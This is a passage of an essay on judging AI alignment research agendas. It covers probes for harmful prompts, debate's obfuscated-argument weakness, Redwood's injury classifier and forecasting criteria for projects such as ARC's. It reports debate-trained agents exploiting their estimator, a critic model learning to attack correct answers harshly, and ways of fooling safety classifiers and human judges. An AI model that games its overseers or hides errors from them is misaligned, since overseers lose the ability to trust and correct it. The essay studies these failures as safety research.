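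Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then looked for a task on which autoencoders might beat simpler methods, and chose detecting prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, which uses all the activations and might therefore learn accidental patterns in its training examples. The researchers expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

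They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some test prompts contained new jailbreaks, wordings that get round a model's safeguards. Others, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters, only looked harmful.

The linear probe was almost perfect even on these prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.999. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features it did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

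Smith and colleagues picked a task they thought would suit autoencoders, so a sound method should have had a good chance of passing. Afterwards they were less sure that even a perfect autoencoder would have won, since "harmful intent", for example, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They found the result disheartening, but it alone wouldn't have made them change direction.

But other researchers were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks that had first seemed to suit them, such as spotting poor-quality data. Two other studies reported failures when using autoencoders to steer models and to make them forget things. Suppose each of these four tests was weak, so that 50% of sound methods and 20% of unsound ones would pass it. One failure would lower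 the chance that the method is sound from 10% to 6.5%, but four independent failures would lower it to 1.7%.

The failures weren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both probing studies. Still, Smith and colleagues argue that if autoencoders were a big step forward, tasks where they outperform other methods shouldn't be so hard to find. That seems right. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool.

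Nanda says sparse autoencoders work well when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but do worse than simpler methods when the concept is already known. The AuditBench results partly fit this, since an autoencoder helped an agent find a hidden bias about AI regulation. The original hope of finding a model's true concepts now looks weaker. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features.

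### Obfuscated arguments

Researchers discovered the most important weakness of debate by having people act as the debaters. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters had several simple tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers responded with a rule that lets an opponent question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answers to suit later arguments.

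They found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which a debater hides a mistake that neither side can locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has identified. The honest debater argues that the number has smaller factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

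- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one claim is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest proof also contains a mistake, likewise without identifying it. A judge who checks a few steps will almost always find them correct in both arguments. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking ten at random gives only a 1% chance of finding it.

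Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. But they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments looked similar. They partly wrote out two, each of which had about 30 steps before it was half finished, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to decide it correctly.

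This failure was informative. Irving and others had warned that perfect play might require too much computation, but the experiments showed that an ordinary dishonest person could create the problem fairly easily. The researchers had already dealt with the simpler tricks, so faulty rules were a less likely explanation. Afterwards they gave up hope that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument people can follow step by step, however long the argument. They now thought a judge could essentially trust only what the debaters had enough computation to check.

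Prover-estimator debate later turned this failure into a success condition, but its proof requires stable arguments, and it is still unclear how many important questions have them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play this version of debate and found that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. The theorem may still be correct, since proving that a good strategy exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

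*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports a more mixed result for a simpler kind of debate about competition mathematics. One debater proposed a solution, the other criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to criticise correct ones in harsh language, and the judge rejected those more often. The researchers say it isn't obvious what success looks like for this kind of run. The experiment succeeded if only the proposed solutions matter, but it partly failed if people need to rely on the judge's verdicts. It wasn't designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, so it leaves that problem open.

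### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research set a target in advance. It wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, would never continue a story with an injury to a character. Injuries stood in for catastrophes that a powerful AI system must not cause even once.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that proposed the next sentence of a fan fiction story and a classifier that rejected sentences until one seemed free of injuries. The accepted sentences had to be about as good as unfiltered ones, because a filter that rejected everything would be perfectly safe but useless. The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. They then used adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that fool a system and developers train it on those inputs. Contractors wrote some of these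 inputs by hand, and later used a tool that suggested which words to change.

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the model's sentences contained an injury. The basic classifier cut this to about 0.003% before any adversarial training, because the researchers could set it to reject anything slightly suspicious without making the stories noticeably worse. After adversarial training the rate was 0.002%, but the difference was too small to measure. In the published version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that the basic classifier and the final one each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set.

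The final classifier was harder to fool deliberately. Contractors using the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a sentence that fooled the final classifier, compared with 13 for the basic one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. This was progress against those attacks, but the classifier was still far from impossible to fool.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that the project fell well short of its target. After the team published its paper, one researcher took about 40 minutes to find a clear failure. The classifier gave a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Redwood also suspects that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks used in training, which wouldn't help against attacks of a different style.

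Having a target made Redwood's failure hard to deny, but the failure revealed little about adversarial training. Redwood's models were too small to learn much from the adversarial examples. Redwood had told its contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. It also updated the classifier only once while they were using the tool. A sound method could easily have failed under those conditions. Redwood accepts this and says it hasn't demonstrated a negative result.

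The task was also a doubtful proxy for avoiding catastrophe. The classifier could miss an injury because it didn't understand the sentence, whereas the catastrophes that most worry Redwood, such as a system hacking a datacentre and feeding false data to its operators, require skill. A system can avoid causing them by not attempting them. Improving the score with a larger model would therefore have taught Redwood little about alignment.

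Redwood said it regretted the positive tone of its first announcement and planned to continue with simpler tasks that a program could check. Researchers still don't know whether adversarial training can rule out catastrophic failures. OpenAI's 2026 plans for its most capable models rely on isolation and monitoring as well as alignment, which is sensible while nobody can show that training alone prevents every serious failure.

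### Side benefits

All three projects produced something useful besides their main results. DeepMind's comparison showed that linear probes needed little compute and worked surprisingly well, and Smith and colleagues suggest using them to monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour. Redwood built a tool that roughly halved the time needed to find weaknesses in its classifier. The debate experiments gave later theorists a precise problem to solve.

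An agenda can also help the field by training researchers whose skills remain useful after people abandon its central idea. Google DeepMind argues that people who have spent years on interpretability are good at working with a model's activations and at testing rival explanations of strange behaviour, even when they no longer want to reverse-engineer the whole network. Redwood says it learned a lot about running this kind of project.

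Side benefits should be judged by what they add to what would have happened anyway. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, for instance, used autoencoders to discover that all the questions in an early dataset were among the harmless prompts, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. They aren't sure they would have noticed this without autoencoders. But Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with a simpler method, looking at the ordinary text that most strongly activated a linear probe. The benefit was real, but it would hardly justify most of a year's research.

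Training is even harder to value, because almost any well-run project trains people. A researcher who spent two years on an unsuccessful agenda might have learned just as much on a successful one. The agenda should get credit only for teaching its staff skills they were unlikely to learn elsewhere, or for bringing in people who would not otherwise have worked on safety.

### Side harms

The standard example of a disputed side harm is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published an influential version in 2017, partly as a contribution to safety. Ziegler and colleagues list learning from human rankings among earlier experimental work on AI safety. OpenAI later used human feedback to train ChatGPT, whose release in November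 2022 began a race to build commercial chatbots.

Critics argue that the method turned language models into attractive products, which drew in money that sped up the development of more dangerous systems. Its defenders reply that companies had strong reasons to make their models follow instructions and would soon have found another way. They add that the method made the models less likely to give harmful answers and let people learn about AI's abilities earlier.

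The size of the harm depends on how much sooner chatbots arrived because safety researchers had worked on the method. If they arrived a month sooner, the harm is probably small, but two years would be a large loss for a field that is short of time. Nobody can observe when they would have arrived otherwise. But the critics are right that this kind of harm was foreseeable, because a model that does what people want is easier to sell. The same argument applies to scalable oversight, which may also produce better training data.

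A project can do harm less visibly by attracting too many people. Smith and colleagues suspect that interpretability researchers put too much effort into sparse autoencoders, largely because they hoped the method would transform the rest of their work. If so, those researchers lost time they could have spent on better methods, even if every paper they wrote was correct.

### When every outcome earns credit

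Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of producing its main result. If it fails, there is a 60% chance that the failure will be informative. If it isn't, there is still a 50% chance that the work will train several good researchers. Someone who counts all three outcomes as success can claim a chance of

10% + (90% × 60%) + (36% × 50%) = 82%

The agenda is no more likely to make AI safe than it was when its leaders put its probability of success at 10%. They could raise the figure further by counting new software, or ideas that another team might use, as success. If every outcome counts as success, readers can learn nothing about the research from the probability of success.

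Crediting only the main result gives researchers little reason to publish failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that few studies had reported that autoencoders failed to help with practical tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say that promising results repeatedly misled them, and that the apparent advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative method. Stopping at the promising results would have produced a more exciting paper but wasted more of other people's time. They came to see a rigorous negative result as an important contribution, and it should count as one, but not as evidence that the agenda succeeded.

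### Stopping rules, time limits and separate accounts

With a stopping rule, researchers state in advance which result would make them give up or move most of their effort elsewhere. DeepMind could have decided to stop unless autoencoder probes matched linear probes on at least two of four tasks. Such a rule prevents a team from deciding after a failure that the test had never mattered. Redwood set a target but didn't say what it would do if it missed. After missing it, the team still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches. That was reasonable given how little the failure revealed, but a team merely attached to its idea could have said the same thing.

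How well a stopping rule works depends on its test. Applied to the 1,000 ideas in the earlier example, the demanding test and the easy one would each keep 90 of the 100 sound ideas, but the demanding test would leave 270 ideas to pursue and the easy one 810. The badly run test would leave 210 but discard 70 of the sound ideas. So the rule should also define a fair attempt, for example by specifying the model size and the number of training rounds.

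Time limits are easier to enforce because nobody has to agree on what a result means. DeepMind's limit of about two weeks applies to open-ended exploration, and Nanda recommends it because most possible projects won't be fruitful and researchers need a way to "fail fast". Two weeks would be far too short for a whole agenda. A longer limit can still end a sound agenda just before it produces useful results, and it does little good if the team can renew it whenever it likes. It is probably best to use a time limit to set the date of a review and a stopping rule to set what the reviewers will look for.

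Stopping also doesn't have to be permanent. Smith and colleagues say they might return to autoencoders if somebody makes significant progress on the method's main problems or finds an especially promising direction. Stating these conditions makes it easier to stop, since the team isn't claiming that the idea can never work.

An agenda's leaders can avoid inflating its credit by reporting each kind of outcome separately. In the example, they would report a 10% chance of the main result, a 54% chance of only an informative failure, an 18% chance of only trained researchers and an 18% chance of none of these. A funder who cares a lot about training can then give it more weight without changing the estimated chance of the main result. Redwood did something close to this when it said its project had been valuable as a learning experience but had produced much less progress on alignment than it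 had hoped.

An assessment of a research agenda should also cover its harms. Training with human feedback was a technical success because models learned to give answers that people prefer. But it isn't sufficient for systems whose work people can't judge. Its effect on the pace of AI development is also still disputed, and anyone who gave the method a single score would have to settle that dispute or ignore it.

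## How vague definitions make probability estimates untestable

If an agenda's leaders give a 10% chance of the main result, someone must later decide whether it was achieved. The rule for deciding is the forecast's *resolution criterion*. Decision analysts check such rules with the *clairvoyance test*, in which they consider whether someone who knew the whole future could answer the question without first asking what it means. "Will ARC employ more than 30 researchers on 1 January 2028?" passes this test, but "Will ARC have made major progress by then?" fails because the clairvoyant would still have to ask what counts as major.

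The wording of a question can change a probability estimate. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten gave probabilities from 5% to 80% for a question about hit songs created by AI, depending on the criteria. It was unclear, for example, whether a song counted if people had composed it and an AI only sang it.

### One forecast, two scores

A common way to mark forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

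Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose someone gives an agenda a 10% chance of success. The forecast scores 0.01 if a strict judge decides that the agenda failed, but 0.81 if a lenient judge decides from the same results that it succeeded.

Scoring one forecast proves little, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Scoring many forecasts doesn't solve the problem if the definition of success is vague. Suppose one person gives each of ten agendas a 10% chance of success and another gives each of them 50%. If a judge with a strict reading of the definition counts one success and a judge with a lenient reading counts five, each forecaster looks accurate to a different judge.

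| Forecaster | Average score, strict judge | Average score, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first forecaster looks much better under the strict judge and much worse under the lenient one, although the research is the same.

Some forecasts are never scored. Matthew_Barnett (2020) posted the question *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project* on the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2020. The site resolved it as "Ambiguous" two years later, so none of the forecasts was judged right or wrong.

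### Christiano's 10%

The most detailed recent estimate for an alignment agenda is Christiano's, from August 2026. In *returning to arc*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its "most ambitious goals" before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. A footnote defines the goals by three conditions, all of which ARC must meet. Only some of the terms would pass the clairvoyance test.

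| Term | Would it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding explanations "automatically" | Nearly | Observers can see whether people had to step in |
| Finding them "efficiently" | No | The footnote gives no limit on cost |
| Models "trained on real-world data" | Yes | The developer knows what data it used |
| Separating what a model learns about the world from how it computes | No | Nobody has a test for whether the two are separate |
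| Estimates at "the level of quality we are targeting" | No | The footnote gives no figure, and ARC could change its target |
| Questions that are "intractable for sampling" | Yes, with a computing budget | Anyone can calculate how many samples an answer would take |
| Questions that should be "straightforward" for someone who understood the model | No | People can disagree about what understanding would make easy |
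| "Broadly superhuman AI" | No | AI may surpass people at proofs years before it surpasses them at choosing what to prove |

Christiano partly fixes one of these in the comments, where he says ARC is prepared to give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. This sets a workable limit on the resources a method can require and a rule for when to abandon it.

The deadline is harder to fix, because it makes the estimate depend on how fast AI will improve as well as on ARC's work. Suppose two people agree that ARC has a 3.5% chance of success in each year that it keeps working. One expects broadly superhuman AI in three years and gives ARC a 10% chance of succeeding by then. The other expects it in 19 years and gives ARC a 49% chance. They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, but someone who saw just the two estimates would think they disagreed about ARC.

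When a reader asked what success would look like for a chess program, Christiano gave an answer that was much easier to test. He said ARC should be able to predict how often one program beats another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. If a program sometimes decides not to play well, the predicted chance of winning should fall in those games. This criterion needs only the names of the programs, a set of positions and a permitted error to pass the clairvoyance test.

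ARC can't yet do this for networks far smaller than a chess program. Christiano says that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone, and that ARC's sense of "explain" is precise enough that the work is obviously unfinished. Another commenter claims to have done it already. According to the commenter's AI-written summary, the 432-parameter network's accuracy is 0.953019 when calculated from its weights, and sampling gives exactly the same figure.

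That agreement is suspiciously close, because an estimate from a million random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.0002 and so should differ from the true accuracy by the fourth decimal place. If two methods agree to six decimal places, both may have used the same inputs, and a method that has to run those inputs is a form of sampling. Outsiders can't check because the commenter has kept the code private. ARC's precise definition of "explain" will settle disputes like this one only if people outside ARC can apply it.

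### When failure would show

Christiano also calls ARC's work a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". If it fails, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. The dates are clear, but "significant" could mean 30% or 60%.

The difference affects what people should conclude if nothing happens. Let s be the chance that a failing ARC discovers its failure by August 2027. If ARC has by then announced neither success nor failure, its chance of eventual success becomes

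0.10 / (1 − 0.90s)

This is about 14% if s is 30%, and about 22% if s is 60%. Anyone who accepts Christiano's numbers should therefore become more hopeful if August 2027 passes without ARC announcing a failure. This tests the claim as long as ARC announces any failure it finds. ARC could also reasonably decide that one method had failed but the wider bet had not, so it would help to name the results that would end the bet.

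### From 10% to 0.4 percentage points

Christiano then estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce takeover risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. Without the example, many readers would have taken "a couple percent" to mean two percentage points, from 20% to 18%, which is five times as much.

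He doesn't show the steps in between, but his text implies roughly this calculation:

relative cut in risk = (0.10 × e × c) + m

Here e is the share of takeover risk that success would remove. The counterfactual share, c, is the share of this benefit that depends on ARC working now, since somebody else might find the same methods anyway. The last term, m, covers what Christiano calls "smaller paths to impact". The total is 0.02, so e × c is 0.2 if m is zero and 0.15 if the smaller paths contribute a quarter of the total.

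| Share of risk that success would remove (e) | Largest possible counterfactual share (c) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 100% |

Christiano writes that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that ARC's work now "significantly increases" the chance of success. The table shows how differently readers could interpret those words. A reader who thinks ARC's methods would nearly eliminate the risk, but that others would probably have found them, could accept 19.6%. So could a reader who expects a modest benefit that only ARC can provide.

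Of the three kinds of success, the 10% concerns technical success, e concerns sufficiency and the final 2% is impact. Only the 10% could plausibly be scored. An AI takeover will either happen or not, and that one outcome can't distinguish a 20% risk from a 19.6% risk. Even if someone could replay history 10,000 times and count the takeovers, chance alone would typically shift the result by 0.4 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between the two risks.

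### Two meanings of "break down"

Christiano's estimate that existing alignment methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down led to a misunderstanding in the comments. One reader took the other 70–80% to be the chance that AI systems would stay aligned with what people intend, but put that chance at zero because his essay says that today's systems are not aligned.

Christiano replied that he was counting only breakdowns that end in a takeover when people try to get competitive work from AI. Existing systems won't take over, so the methods haven't broken down by his definition, although they already have by the reader's.

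Suppose superhuman AI arrives in 2035 and does valuable work without taking over, but still cheats on some tasks. A forecast of 25% for "existing methods break down" would score 0.06 by Christiano's definition and 0.56 by the reader's. Neither person would learn anything about the other's judgement, because they had forecast different events.

Another exchange concerned Christiano's statement that it was "fairly likely" that AI would take over because developers had badly applied methods that could have worked. A reader pointed out that this seemed at odds with his overall probability of a takeover, which was about 20–30%. The reader was right, because a takeover caused by bad implementation is one kind of takeover and can't be more probable than takeovers in general. "Fairly likely" would therefore have to mean less than about 30%. Christiano explained that he only meant those worlds wouldn't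 be "a cakewalk".

### OpenAI's four-year goal

The Superalignment goal that OpenAI announced in July 2023 had a clear deadline, but its task, to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment", was vague. Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that this meant the general technical measures for aligning a vastly superhuman system with a set of human values. Even someone who could see the future would need to ask which measures were enough before judging whether the goal had been met.

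Leike also gave two milestones. After two years, the team should know which techniques would make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy, with mostly engineering left to do. After three years, it should have mostly finished building that researcher. Outsiders could have used these dates to judge whether the project was on course. But Leike added that the work might take longer if AI improved slowly, since the problem would then be less urgent. This makes sense as a plan, but it means a missed milestone need not count against the team.

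He was more specific about interpretability. He would find it "really cool" if researchers used interpretability on a reward model the size of GPT-4 and learned something about it that nobody knew before. Such a result would be fairly easy to recognise, though a trivial discovery would also count.

Leike said that if capable enough AI arrived on schedule and the team still missed its goal, the team would have to tell the public. He also wanted independent assessment, because a company can easily convince itself of whatever suits it. He worried most about a system that was probably aligned, with a few experts still unsure and the company losing money every week it waited. In that situation, it would be unclear whether OpenAI had met its requirement to convince the research community.

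OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, before the first milestone.

### Questions on forecasting sites

On the day OpenAI announced the goal, NMorrison (2023) turned it into a Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*. By June 2026, 218 people had made forecasts, and the probability on Metaculus was 1%.

A clairvoyant could check whether OpenAI made an announcement, but an announcement is different from a solution. OpenAI could announce a success that most researchers reject, or another company could solve the problem. The question also closes on 30 June 2027, five days before OpenAI's four-year deadline, so an announcement on 3 July would meet that deadline but still count as a no.

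Manifold, where people bet play money on questions that anyone can write, has two questions about what OpenAI will admit. The answer to *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* is yes if the company claims more than 95% confidence. The answer to *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* is yes if it states confidence below 70%. If OpenAI says it is 80% sure, both answers are no. The gap between the thresholds sensibly keeps a doubtful claim from counting as either success or failure, but someone who saw only one of the answers might misread it.

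Other questions depend on a person's judgement. On Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, a bettor asked whether the "core technical challenges" were the ones Yudkowsky recognised or the ones OpenAI did. The question's writer chose Yudkowsky's. The bettor then wondered whether the answer was already no, since OpenAI was working on its own version of the problem.

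Naming a judge technically makes any question pass the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant knows what the judge will decide. But forecasters then have to predict the judge as well as the research. One example is Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful*, which is about whether anyone will find a useful pattern inside a language model that AI researchers and cognitive scientists would not have recognised in 2006. Its long description reduces the problem by ruling out many near misses, such as a stored fact about where the Eiffel Tower is, but Yudkowsky still makes the final decision. The probability was 26% in May 2026.

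The Superalignment questions were settled for reasons that had little to do with alignment techniques. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* required an advance as important for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for deep learning. It gave one precise example, in which researchers would find the circuit that does addition in GPT-3, show how it developed, and edit the weights to introduce a specific error, such as carrying a digit two places instead of one. Anything the writer recognised on an "I know it when I see it" basis would also count. But the answer would be no if the team dissolved, which it did in May 2024. The Yudkowsky question had a similar clause and ended the same week. Both answers correctly record that the team didn't succeed, but they are poor evidence about whether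 its methods would have worked. A forecaster who expected a quarrel inside the company would have scored well without knowing anything about alignment.

Like Amodei's target for 2027, questions about interpretability can leave unclear what level of performance counts as success. Manifold's *AI honesty #3* asks whether tools will reliably detect deception by 2027. Its creator had no clear definition of "deceptive" and would accept one that covered even 40% of the usual meaning. Asked what "reliable" meant, the creator said that a tool with almost no false alarms would count if it caught 30% of deceptions but not if it caught 1%. This leaves unclear whether a tool that caught 10% would count.

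The 33% shown on Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* could mean that researchers have done a third of the work or that they have a one-in-three chance of finishing it. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* features a prediction by Eric Ho, founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, that people will "fully decode neural nets by 2028". The prediction has a date but no criterion for success, so on 1 January 2029 his supporters and critics could both claim to have been right.

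### Precise questions about the wrong thing

If researchers replace a vague term with something countable, the countable thing may not matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes bettors who predict events correctly but lose on a technicality in the criteria. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, made a more general point in a 2015 class (Edge, 2015) that tournament questions have to be small so that people can settle them rigorously, while the questions that matter for policy are large.

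A commenter on Christiano's essay thinks this problem is especially serious for alignment. People can specify what counts as a system opening a file without permission. They have no comparable measure of whether an employee did what a manager really wanted, which may depend on the purpose of the request, the manager's mistakes and the effects on other people. The commenter argues that formal guarantees work by leaving out most of what people care about. This is a strong objection to treating any one precise question as a definition of alignment.

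Tetlock's reply was to use clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one. Suppose someone gives ARC a 10% chance of meeting its three conditions. They also think researchers have a 90% chance of explaining AlgZoo's 432-parameter network by the end of 2027 if ARC is going to succeed, and a 30% chance if it isn't. An explanation by then would raise the 10% to 25%, and the lack of one would lower it to 1.6%. A second question might concern chess programs. If researchers do explain the network, and the chance of a yes to the second question is 80% if ARC is going to succeed and 20% if it isn't, then a yes would raise the estimate from 25% to 57%, and a no would lower it to about 8%.

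The conditional probabilities are also judgements, and nobody can check them for years. Still, two people who disagree about ARC can now see whether they disagree about the next result or about what that result would mean. A cluster is useful only if its questions cover different things. Five precisely worded questions about accuracy on toy networks would still leave out real-world data.

Metaculus links its OpenAI question to another on what percentage of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. This second question covers some of what an announcement leaves out. Its forecast fell from 40.6% in September 2025 to 19.8% in June 2026, though only about 40 people had contributed. A survey result is easy to check and comes closer than an announcement to OpenAI's requirement of convincing the research community, but the experts could all be wrong.

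In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) agree that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for extreme risks, because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements about matters that can't be scored objectively, including which questions are worth asking. This gives feedback within weeks, but it can't expose a mistake that the whole group shares.

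Clusters also take a lot of work to write and settle. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses language models to do both. Earlier automated systems relied on regular data such as weather and share prices, which have no equivalent for most alignment research. Automation could make large clusters practical, but a language model can't settle a question that depends on "the level of quality we are targeting" any better than a person can.

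### A vague claim rewritten

"Researchers will soon be able to explain a small trained network" is a vague claim of the kind that ARC's AlgZoo milestone could make testable. A resolvable version, adapted from ARC's open challenge, might be that, by 31 December 2027, somebody will have published a program that meets these conditions:

1. It estimates how often AlgZoo's 432-parameter network gives the right answer, and does the same for 100 copies with random changes to their weights. The changes are large enough to move the accuracy by several percentage points, and the organisers choose them only after the authors have fixed the program and any advice it uses.
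2. On each copy, it uses no more computing power than 10,000 runs of the network.
3. Its average squared error over the copies is no larger than the expected squared error of 10,000 random samples. The organisers measure each copy's true accuracy on a billion random inputs.
4. At least two of three referees, whom the organisers name in advance and who have never worked for ARC, agree that the program never assumes that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has.

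The authors may use AI systems, and the answer is no if nobody has met all four conditions by the deadline.

Sampling at this budget has a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points for the original network, so the third condition sets a definite level. The organisers change the weights last, so the authors can't just store the answers in the program. The fourth condition still depends on judgement because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but everyone knows beforehand who will judge.

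A yes would address only a small part of Christiano's first condition and would not address real-world data, so a forecast on this question can't replace his 10% estimate. But the forecast can be scored. Someone who gives yes a 40% chance today will score 0.36 if the answer is yes and 0.16 if it is no.
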